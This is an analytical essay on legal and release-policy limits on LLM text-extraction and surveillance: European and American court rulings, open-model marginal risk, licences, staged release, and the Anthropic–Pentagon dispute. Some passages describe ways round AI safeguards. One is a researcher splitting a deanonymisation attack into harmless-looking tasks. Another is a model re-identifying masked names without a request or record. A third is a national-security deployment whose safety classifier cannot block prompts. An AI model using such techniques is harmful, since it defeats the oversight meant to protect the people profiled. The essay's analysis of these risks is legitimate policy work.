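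At federal level, the police and the intelligence services are treated separately. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) criticises bills that would give automated analysis to the federal criminal police and the federal police. It argues that officers looking for specific information could end up searching far more data, and that the bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. On 20 October 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described such powers as planned.

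Germany's intelligence services had been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without specific legal rules, according to the technology policy think tank interface. By mid-November 2026, the German parliament, the Bundestag, had passed a reform that gives them new AI powers. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?* that lawmakers treated a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" that freed them from established requirements. They are also puzzled that the reform restrains the foreign and domestic services differently, when in their view the domestic service deserves stricter control.

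### European courts on bulk collection

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case that followed Snowden's leaks, the European Court of Human Rights accepted in principle that states may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats. But it found that Britain's system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The court's judgments bind 46 countries.

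The judges divided bulk interception into four stages: collection, automated filtering, examination by analysts, and later use of the results. The intrusion grows at each stage, so they required safeguards throughout. Britain had failed to provide two of these safeguards: approval of the operation at the outset by a body independent of the government, and further internal approval for search terms linked to an identifiable person.

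LLMs do not fit neatly into these stages, because a model that reads for meaning does part of the analyst's work while it filters. The court's rule on search terms may also share the gap in the American rule on Section 702 searches and fail to cover a request to find protest organisers, because that request names nobody. The court's broader principle, that safeguards must increase as the intrusion does, still covers such a request.

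The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, ruled on the automated screening of air passengers in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). It required officials to set the screening criteria in advance, and ruled out self-learning systems that change those criteria without human review. It also noted that it may be impossible to explain why an AI system flagged a passenger, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The judges were also cautious because individual review had cleared at least five out of six people whom automated screening flagged in 2018 and 2019. An extraction model with a fixed schema doesn't rewrite its own criteria, so the ban would not necessarily cover it, but the court's concern about explanation would still apply.

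### Data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most employers, companies and public bodies. An organisation needs a legal basis for processing personal data and may not freely reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. It may process data about health, political opinions or union membership only under listed exceptions, one of which covers public health if a law provides suitable safeguards. In 2022 the Court of Justice extended this restriction to data that reveals such facts indirectly, so an employer can't avoid it by having a model infer union membership from hints.

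Another exception applies when people have "manifestly made public" the sensitive data themselves. A union organiser who announces her membership on a public page loses some protection, although the other rules still apply. The three people with measles in Keller's sentence keep their full protection, because somebody else disclosed their illness.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Scoring visa holders could fall under the same rule if officials nearly always followed the score. Police fall under a separate directive, which lets them process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. Neither law covers national security, which the EU treaties leave to member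 states.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for particular uses of AI. Its bans have applied since February 2025, but they cover little text extraction. The Act prohibits systems that infer union membership or political opinions from biometric data, such as a face, but not systems that infer them from emails. Two other bans are more relevant. One covers certain kinds of social scoring, and the other predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. A police force could avoid the second ban by also basing its predictions on objective facts linked to a crime.

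Systems that the Act classes as high-risk are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Public bodies that use these systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes some systems for profiling people in criminal investigations and for assessing visa applicants. Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually belong in this class.

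Police may not yet have to meet every duty that comes with that classification. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date the duties begin for these uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Clarke judged the Commission's 2021 first draft of the Act far too weak, scoring it 14.7 out of 50 against a set of principles for responsible AI. The score is out of date, since lawmakers later added the assessment of fundamental rights, among other changes. His complaint about broad exemptions is still relevant, because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company operates them. The same model can therefore be high-risk when police use it in a fraud investigation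 but fall outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it to search for spies.

Britain is no longer subject to EU law, though the human-rights court's rulings still bind it. Privacy International (2025) told a parliamentary committee that for nearly a decade the government had missed chances to create a legal basis for its AI tools while continuing to deploy them. If the group is right, many British deployments would be hard to justify at the first step of the human-rights test, whatever their benefits.

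### What American courts protect

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. For decades, courts held that people lose much of this protection for information they give to a third party, such as a bank or phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that doctrine, holding that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location records because these reveal so much about the person's life.

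The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Witness accounts and camera footage suggested that the robber had been talking on a phone, but police did not know the robber's name. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search for phones that had been near the building. Prosecutors argued that Okello Chatrie had no expectation of privacy because he had voluntarily turned on Google's location history, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

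On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that acquiring Chatrie's location data was a search. *Carpenter* concerned days or months of records, while *Chatrie* concerned a few hours, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The dissenting judges warned of "seismic" implications for the Fourth Amendment, according to CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026).

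The Supreme Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. According to the American law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether police had shown probable cause and whether the warrant was specific enough. Appeals courts had already disagreed. One in Richmond upheld Chatrie's conviction, while another in New Orleans held in a separate case that the Constitution forbids all geofence warrants because they are general warrants.

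The open question matters for extraction because a geofence search starts from a place and finds unknown people, much as a model can start from a description and find everyone who fits it. A warrant to search a whole population's messages for protest organisers would look very doubtful if courts adopt the New Orleans view. If they accept well-drafted geofence warrants instead, police will be able to argue that well-drafted searches by description should be allowed too.

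### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

American agencies can often avoid the warrant requirement by buying commercially available information, which is personal data that anyone, including a government, can buy from data brokers. The agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits what the government can force a company to hand over, but not what it can buy.

Just Security cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes included browsing histories or the contents of messages. The Pentagon has not revealed how much data it buys or what it does with it, so these reports are stronger evidence that the military had access to the data than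 that it abused it.

Under premise 4's definition, the weakest points are necessity and independent review. A 2024 policy on commercially available information requires agencies to give extra protection to sensitive data, but each agency decides what counts as sensitive. One criterion, for example, is whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of identifiable information about Americans, but the policy doesn't specify how much that is. Agencies also choose which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access or requiring a written justification. An agency could therefore follow the policy without anyone outside the agency checking whether a milder method would have worked.

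Members of Congress have tried to stop the purchases. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026), who works for the American privacy group EPIC, supports that bill and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act. Either bill would end both the purchases and the warrantless searches for Americans' messages in foreign-intelligence data. He argues that the purchases defeat the purpose of a 2015 law that banned the bulk collection of domestic data under the main US foreign-intelligence statute. A ban on purchases would still leave agencies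 free to run extraction models on public posts and on data they already hold.

### Rules for data the agencies already hold

Section 702, the programme that collects foreigners' messages along with those of Americans they contact, lapsed in June 2026 because lawmakers disagreed about reforms and an intelligence nomination, but collection continued under earlier court approvals. The programme's record gives some reason to doubt internal safeguards. The court that supervises it found "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI, including searches for people arrested during protests.

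Some American judges treat a later search as a separate constitutional question. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, an appeals court held in 2019 that searching stored Section 702 data can require its own justification. In a decision released in January 2025, a trial judge concluded that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for an American resident's messages. These rulings are closer to the German court's reasoning than the government's position on purchased data is.

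LLMs also weaken rules that agencies follow in good faith. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must make a formal request. Just Security warns that a model could work out the identity from context, with no request and no obvious record. Agencies must normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official confirms its intelligence value in writing. A model could draft thousands of these justifications, and an official who signs that many is unlikely to examine each one.

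In 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, with a framework of safeguards that relied almost entirely on agencies to supervise themselves. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with one that requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law, without explaining how. The administration planned a more detailed framework for September 2026. Even well-written policies of this kind are fragile, because a later president can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

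### The argument that lawful data needs no new authority

Security services have a serious argument against additional rules. They say that if officers may already read a file, using software to read it faster gives them no new power. A law that let 50 officers read a seized archive for a month but forbade them to search it with a program in an hour would waste their time and expose more private messages to human readers. People might also die if the archive contained a warning of an attack and officers found it too late. The Pentagon's chief technology officer took a related position in the dispute with Anthropic, arguing that existing law already bars mass surveillance of Americans and that no further restriction was necessary.

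British agencies have made a narrower case. They hold bulk personal datasets, which contain information about very large groups of people, most of whom are of no intelligence interest. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the agencies argue that the datasets help them find potential terrorists and future informants. They wanted looser rules for datasets in which people have a "low or no expectation of privacy". The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), by the barrister David Anderson, examined their proposal for a "light-touch" system, and Parliament created one in 2024. The agencies' request to Parliament is better evidence that they found the existing rules too burdensome than that analysis needs no rules.

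Critics reply that the effects of reading messages change with scale. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that AI could let investigations cover far more people, and gave this as the reason for oversight. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) examined the intrusion caused by automated analysis in agencies that already have legal powers to obtain data. If analysis can itself intrude on people's privacy, permission to collect a message can't justify every later use of it. Otherwise, an agency that collected millions of messages to find one bomber would be free to sort the senders by religion.

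The German court's lowest threshold reflects the sound part of the security services' argument. If police learn no more from software than they could realistically have learned by slower work, the ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough. Extracting an address from a warrant that an officer is about to read would probably qualify, but extracting political views from a population's messages would not, because police could not realistically read them all. If 100 million people each wrote 1,000 sentences a year, reading them at five seconds per sentence would occupy about 69,000 full-time staff for a year.

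## Whether restricting the release of a model helps

Courts and lawmakers deal with organisations that already have a model. Developers of extraction models could act earlier, by withholding a model, choosing who may have it, or attaching conditions to its use. Premise 5 is that such restrictions can change the outcome. The main reason to doubt it is that an employer or police force that can't get one extraction model can usually get another.

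### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the openness of AI models by this standard. The standard seems to favour releasing a small extraction model. GLiNER2 is already free to download, so withholding a similar model would not stop an employer from listing union members, but it could deprive a hospital of a better way to redact its records.

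In March 2026, Zhao defended the release of WebPII by arguing that people who want to conduct surveillance already have other tools, and that releasing privacy tools benefits privacy overall.

Zhao's results show that the existing methods were not equivalent to the smaller detector. On pages from a shopping site absent from the training data, the detector scored 0.753 for locating sensitive items, while the best existing method scored 0.357. The detector took 20 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.9 seconds, so a million screenshots would take under six hours instead of 34 days. But this speed helps redaction far more than spying, because a redaction tool has to act before the screenshot leaves the computer, while a spy can take time to read stored screenshots. The argument is plausible for this tool, though Zhao did not measure how much more a spy could learn with it.

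### How much one extraction model adds

Wang and colleagues came closer to a measurement by running CALON and several other extraction models on the same texts. The table compares CALON's F1 with that of the best other model on each test.

| What the model had to find | Best other model | CALON | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in forms and messages | 56.1 | 68.8 | 12.7 |
| Personal details in legal documents | 52.8 | 53.2 | 0.4 |
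| Personal details in medical documents | 53.5 | 53.5 | 0 |
| Relations in news and encyclopaedia text | 10.6 | 36.0 | 25.4 |
| Event triggers in emails | 0.5 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

Tools equivalent to CALON exist for medical documents but not for extracting relations. However, this comparison covers only extraction models. LLMs such as GPT-5.5 might close some of the gap on relations, at a higher price.

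Price is the basis of one objection to the marginal-risk argument, since a tool that does the same work for less money lets more people do it. In Wang and colleagues' speed test, GLiNER2 processed 22 sentences a second, against CALON's 120. At $2 an hour for a processor, extracting from a year of messages by 100 million people, or 100 billion sentences, would cost less than $500,000 with CALON. With GLiNER2 it would cost about $2.5 million:

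100 billion sentences / 22 per second ≈ 1.26 million hours

A government that could afford the first sum could also afford the second. The objection to release is strong for the first cheap extraction model, which made such searches affordable, and much weaker for each later one.

Skill matters more for small users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have prepared, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Nobody needs to do this for a small encoder, which scores whatever text it receives and has no trained refusals to remove. GLiNER2 also has a web demonstration in which people can define a schema without writing code.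 Such an interface may add more risk than an improvement of a few points in F1, because it lets people who could not use the earlier tools extract information.

The argument also depends on language. Many extractors already exist for English, but the first good one for a spoken dialect or a minority language has no equivalent. Israel's Unit 8200 had to train its own model to handle Arabic dialects, which a poorer security service could not easily do. Wang and colleagues trained and tested CALON only in English, so their results are not evidence that a Uyghur version would be low-risk. Releasing a model for such a language could also do more good, because health agencies and human-rights groups lack tools for it too.

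Even where each release adds little, the total can be large. Suppose that each of ten releases cuts the cost of a profile by 20%. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, yet together they have cut the cost by 89%:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of this effect, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date as well as with its latest rival. The comparison would reveal the trend but not stop it, because one developer who held back would achieve little unless the others did the same.

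Finally, a developer can publish a closed model later but can't recall an open one, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as having "no undo button". The 2025 safety report adds that developers can't ensure every copy receives safety updates. These limits are a good reason to delay an open release when a model's effects are uncertain. They matter less for a model that adds almost nothing to what is already available, since recalling it would leave equivalent models in circulation. But someone may later combine an old extractor with a new agent, a use the extractor's developer had no chance to assess.

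### What would measure the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a six-step test:

1. Specify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
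5. Judge how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. None of the studies was about surveillance or profiling.

They reached different answers for two threats. They judged that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found that open models added considerably to the risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because the models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused documented harm.

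Extraction resembles both cases. As with software flaws, older tools exist, and a provider can't easily separate proper requests from improper ones. Personnel software and an employer looking for union members may both extract names and affiliations. But people have a harder time defending themselves than a company fixing a flaw in its program, because they can't easily remove years of posts and messages from other people's archives.

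A useful experiment would start with a specific misuser, such as a manager who can't program and wants to find union members in 100,000 staff emails. Researchers could write artificial emails with known answers and give volunteers a fixed time and budget. All the volunteers could use keyword search, older extractors and commercial LLMs, and a randomly chosen half would also get the new model. The added risk would be the difference between the groups in members found, money spent and people wrongly named. If volunteers found 60 of 100 members without the new model and 62 with it, withholding it would protect about two people, compared with 40 if they found 20 without it and 60 with it. Repeating the test with skilled programmers and in other languages would show who gains most from a release.

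F1 scores cannot replace such a test, because they don't include the time people spend writing schemas, correcting mistakes or joining records. The test would also have to allow for later improvements, since training on a few thousand labelled emails might raise an extractor's score considerably. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing an open model by what a capable user could get from it after further training.

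### Ethics statements

Many developers release a model and warn about misuse in the accompanying paper, but they differ in whom they ask to act. In 2021 the developers of one event-extraction method warned that people might run it on private data without authorisation, and encouraged regulators to reduce the risk. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues named data harvesting and surveillance as possible misuses of better extraction. They advised users to process only data they have a legal right to process and to keep human oversight where the stakes are high.

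In their October 2026 warning about aggregation, Wang and colleagues similarly advise users to respect privacy and the conditions under which the data was obtained, and to review the model's output before it affects anyone. Zaratiana and colleagues' GLiNER2 paper includes no statement about misuse, although it discusses privacy as a reason to run the model locally. These examples do not show what most extraction papers contain.

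Advice to users can help a careful hospital, but it offers little protection against an organisation with broad legal powers. The police in Hesse had a legal right to analyse their databases until the constitutional court ruled otherwise, so they could have fully followed Liu and colleagues' first recommendation. Users may also never see the advice, since they can install a model from a download site without opening the paper.

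Appealing to regulators at least brings the problem to people with power over users. But to be useful, the appeal would have to specify what to look for, such as the kinds of text the method works on and the records it produces. Without those details, regulators learn only that extraction can process private data.

### Model cards and licences

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers and users of open models have not settled how to divide responsibility for safety. They ask developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others, and a model card is a natural place for this.

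A police force could learn from a model card for CALON that the model finds almost no event details in emails, which might prevent a bad purchase. But the card gives the developer no control over a buyer who doesn't care about accuracy, and good documentation can help someone choose the right model to misuse. The case for cards therefore rests on preventing accidents, and there is little evidence that they deter deliberate misuse.

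Statements of intended use can also conflict with the licence, which sets the legal terms. Liu and colleagues wrote that their materials were solely for research and that commercial use would need appropriate licensing. But they planned to publish their code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. A company that sells staff monitoring could therefore use the code without breaking the licence, despite the statement.

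The Apache 2.0 licence that covers GLiNER2 likewise does not limit what the model can be used for. By contrast, the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual LLM released in 2022, forbids certain applications in law enforcement and immigration, such as using text profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. Meta's rules for Llama 3.1 forbid collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without the legally required rights and consents. That rule is a weak constraint on governments, which can give themselves the legal right.

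To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify the user and find a court with power over them. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that licence restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Llama's record fits this view. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that its rules prohibited such use, but it could not take back the model. OpenAI learned of the Chinese monitoring tool, which apparently ran on Llama 3.1, only because somebody used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code. There is no well-known case of a developer using a licence to shut down a surveillance programme.

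Licences may have more effect on companies that fear lawsuits or need to satisfy customers' lawyers. A firm that sells personnel software in Europe, for example, can be identified and has assets and a reputation to lose. Cloud services that specialise in hosting models also know which models their customers run, so a developer could ask them to act on a breach. A licence restriction on surveillance therefore probably deters some commercial users but hardly any security agencies.

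### Gated, hosted and staged release

Developers who want more control can approve each person before they download a model. Meta did this with the first LLaMA model in February 2023, offering it to selected researchers. By March copies were spreading through file-sharing networks. One dishonest or careless recipient is enough to defeat a gate, so its strength depends heavily on how many people pass through it. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, but with 1,000 it is over 99%:

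1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.99

Gated downloads can therefore protect a short trial among trusted testers, but not a popular research tool for years.

A developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let people send it text through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Only this form of release preserves that control, but harmful requests may look harmless. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block attempts to identify pseudonymous users, because their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which also have ordinary uses. The researcher Tianshi Li had earlier bypassed an LLM's safeguards by splitting the same kind of attack into tasks that looked harmless. A request to extract names and employers gives a provider even less reason for suspicion.

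Staged release delays wider access to a model while the developer looks for problems. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019, from the smallest in February to the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is unclear whether the delay prevented some misuse or there was little to prevent. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the largest version in August, which shows that a developer can control the timing of access only until someone else builds an equivalent model.

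Tse and colleagues describe a recent version of the practice, the release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.AI. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so this is partly the developer's own account.

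Their framework would do little about surveillance even if every developer followed it. It suspends release when a model crosses a "red line" on cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, mass manipulation or loss of control over AI. A model could pass all these tests and still be excellent at profiling people. The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well below the most capable ones. That makes sense for biological weapons, where danger tends to rise with ability, but reading a whole population's messages also depends on price, and a small model may suit that task better than an expensive one.

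Filtering the training data, the most durable safeguard in the framework, does not work for extraction models either. Developers can filter out hazardous material so that a model never learns, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and an extraction model always works on text that the user supplies. A developer also could not remove a model's ability to find someone's union without badly damaging its ability to find their employer, because the two abilities are almost the same.

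### Withholding code and prompts

Researchers who study profiling often publish their findings but not their tools. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, exact prompts, tool settings, matching code and processed datasets. They argued that publishing the findings added little risk, because any moderately sophisticated person could already carry out such an attack with available models, and that users and platforms needed to know about the danger. They withheld the code because it would make an attack trivial for someone without those skills. Developers of earlier methods, including the one that linked Netflix ratings to IMDb profiles, had often withheld their code too.

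A natural test of withholding a method's details took place in early 2026. Li had identified six scientists in Anthropic's partly redacted interviews and published only a general description of the method. A few weeks later, Lermen and colleagues reported nine probable identifications in the same collection, using their own agent. Withholding the details had evidently not stopped another expert team, although it may still have stopped a stalker or an angry colleague who could run a finished program but not build one.

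That protection is unlikely to last, since Lermen and colleagues expect future LLMs to let nearly anyone carry out the attack. Withholding the code also hinders research, because other researchers cannot rerun the system to check its reported precision, and people who design defences have to build their own attack before they can test them. Sharing the code privately with a few trusted teams could reduce these problems, and a gated release that small would have a reasonable chance of not leaking.

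### Who bears the cost of restriction

Restrictions are a serious problem for people who need to keep text private. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiNER, the predecessor of GLiNER2, became popular for redacting personal data because it runs on ordinary computers. If such a model were available only through an API, a hospital would have to send patients' names to an outside company to redact them. A journalist who uploaded leaked police files could expose the source to anyone who obtained the provider's records.

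Restricting release would also hurt small research groups. Zaratiana and colleagues note that recurring API charges can be prohibitive in developing countries. With an open model, such groups can use methods like that of Liu and colleagues, which raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters on names in news text to 65.1, close to the 65.8 that a model with 8 billion achieved without it. Open weights also let researchers adapt a model to a language that commercial providers neglect, and repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor and colleagues say companies have undermined such repetition by regularly retiring closed models.

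A well-funded security agency loses much less from a restriction, because it can train its own model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 computing prices, and a specialised extractor is far smaller. Restricting general extraction models therefore mainly affects users with little money. These include small employers and provincial police forces, which gain the most from cheap surveillance, but also the groups that investigate them.

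Withholding makes more sense for tools that mainly help find or expose particular people, such as a finished deanonymisation agent or an extractor trained to recognise protest organisers, because it hinders unskilled misusers more and legitimate users less. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about abusive sexual images. They thought that stopping the spread of general image models was generally infeasible, but that acting against the distribution of versions tailored to the abuse was feasible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) likewise highlights a policy brief that urges governments to look for "downstream choke points", places after a model's release where intervention would be more effective. A website that hosts models could remove an extractor advertised for naming protesters and leave GLiNER2 in place, though anyone who had already downloaded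 the extractor would keep it.

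## Restricting how models and data are used

After releasing a model, a provider can still set conditions of use, refuse requests and close accounts. Governments can restrict exports of surveillance technology, and holders of personal data can decline to supply it. Premise 5 holds only if at least some of these measures reach the organisations that people fear most. The hardest public test of conditions of use has been a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was still in the courts in November 2026.

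### What the main providers forbid

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids users to aggregate, monitor or profile other people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. It also bans social scoring and requires OpenAI's approval for national-security work. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. It also prohibits finding content for a government to censor. Google's policy of December 2024 bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent.

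An employer who used a model to identify union members from staff emails would probably break OpenAI's rule, because this is profiling people by a sensitive trait. Under the other two policies, whether this is allowed depends more on consent, and many employment contracts already include consent to the monitoring of work email.

Providers enforce these rules by looking for suspicious requests, blocking some of them, and closing accounts. OpenAI banned the accounts of users who had described the "Qianyue" monitoring tool for Chinese authorities. Those users could no longer use the accounts for help with copywriting and programming, but the tool itself apparently ran on Llama, which OpenAI could not shut off.

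Enforcement of usage limits is weakest for the customers with the most power to watch people. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and making users accept its policy. Claude Gov, the version for national-security agencies, has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were therefore "purely contractual", and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a forbidden use by technical means.

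Agencies have a practical reason to want fewer safeguards. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A health agency is the kind of user that defenders of extraction have in mind, so a provider that blocks more requests will also block some of the best uses.

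### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

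In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Atlantic reported that the talks failed over the Pentagon's wish to analyse bulk data about Americans, such as search histories, location records and card payments.

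On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without its limits on use.

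Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal notice followed on 4 March.

The Pentagon's written case came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

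### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The second, from 2018, refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

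The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law. In April it had refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic has no remote off-switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

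Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deceptive, subversive acts, and thought the law did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November.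 In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute shows that a contract clause can matter, since the Pentagon gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite" rather than accept two limits. But Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the analysis it objected to, because other companies could supply the tools. Hegseth had told Anthropic in their February meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and in May it reached AI agreements with eight companies. His January order required the "any lawful use" language in all such contracts, so those companies presumably accepted it in some form.

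### Whether a vendor should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument rests on democracy as well as military convenience, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If vendors could choose which lawful operations to support, a change of management might alter what the armed forces can do. Michael also complained that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions only if officials called to request them in real time, which would be unworkable in an emergency. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) says the California decision gives too little weight to this uncertainty.

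Anthropic accepted part of the argument, with Amodei writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the company maintained that it could decline to supply a product for uses it thought unsafe, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Refusing to sell is not a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, so the Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to punish the one that refused.

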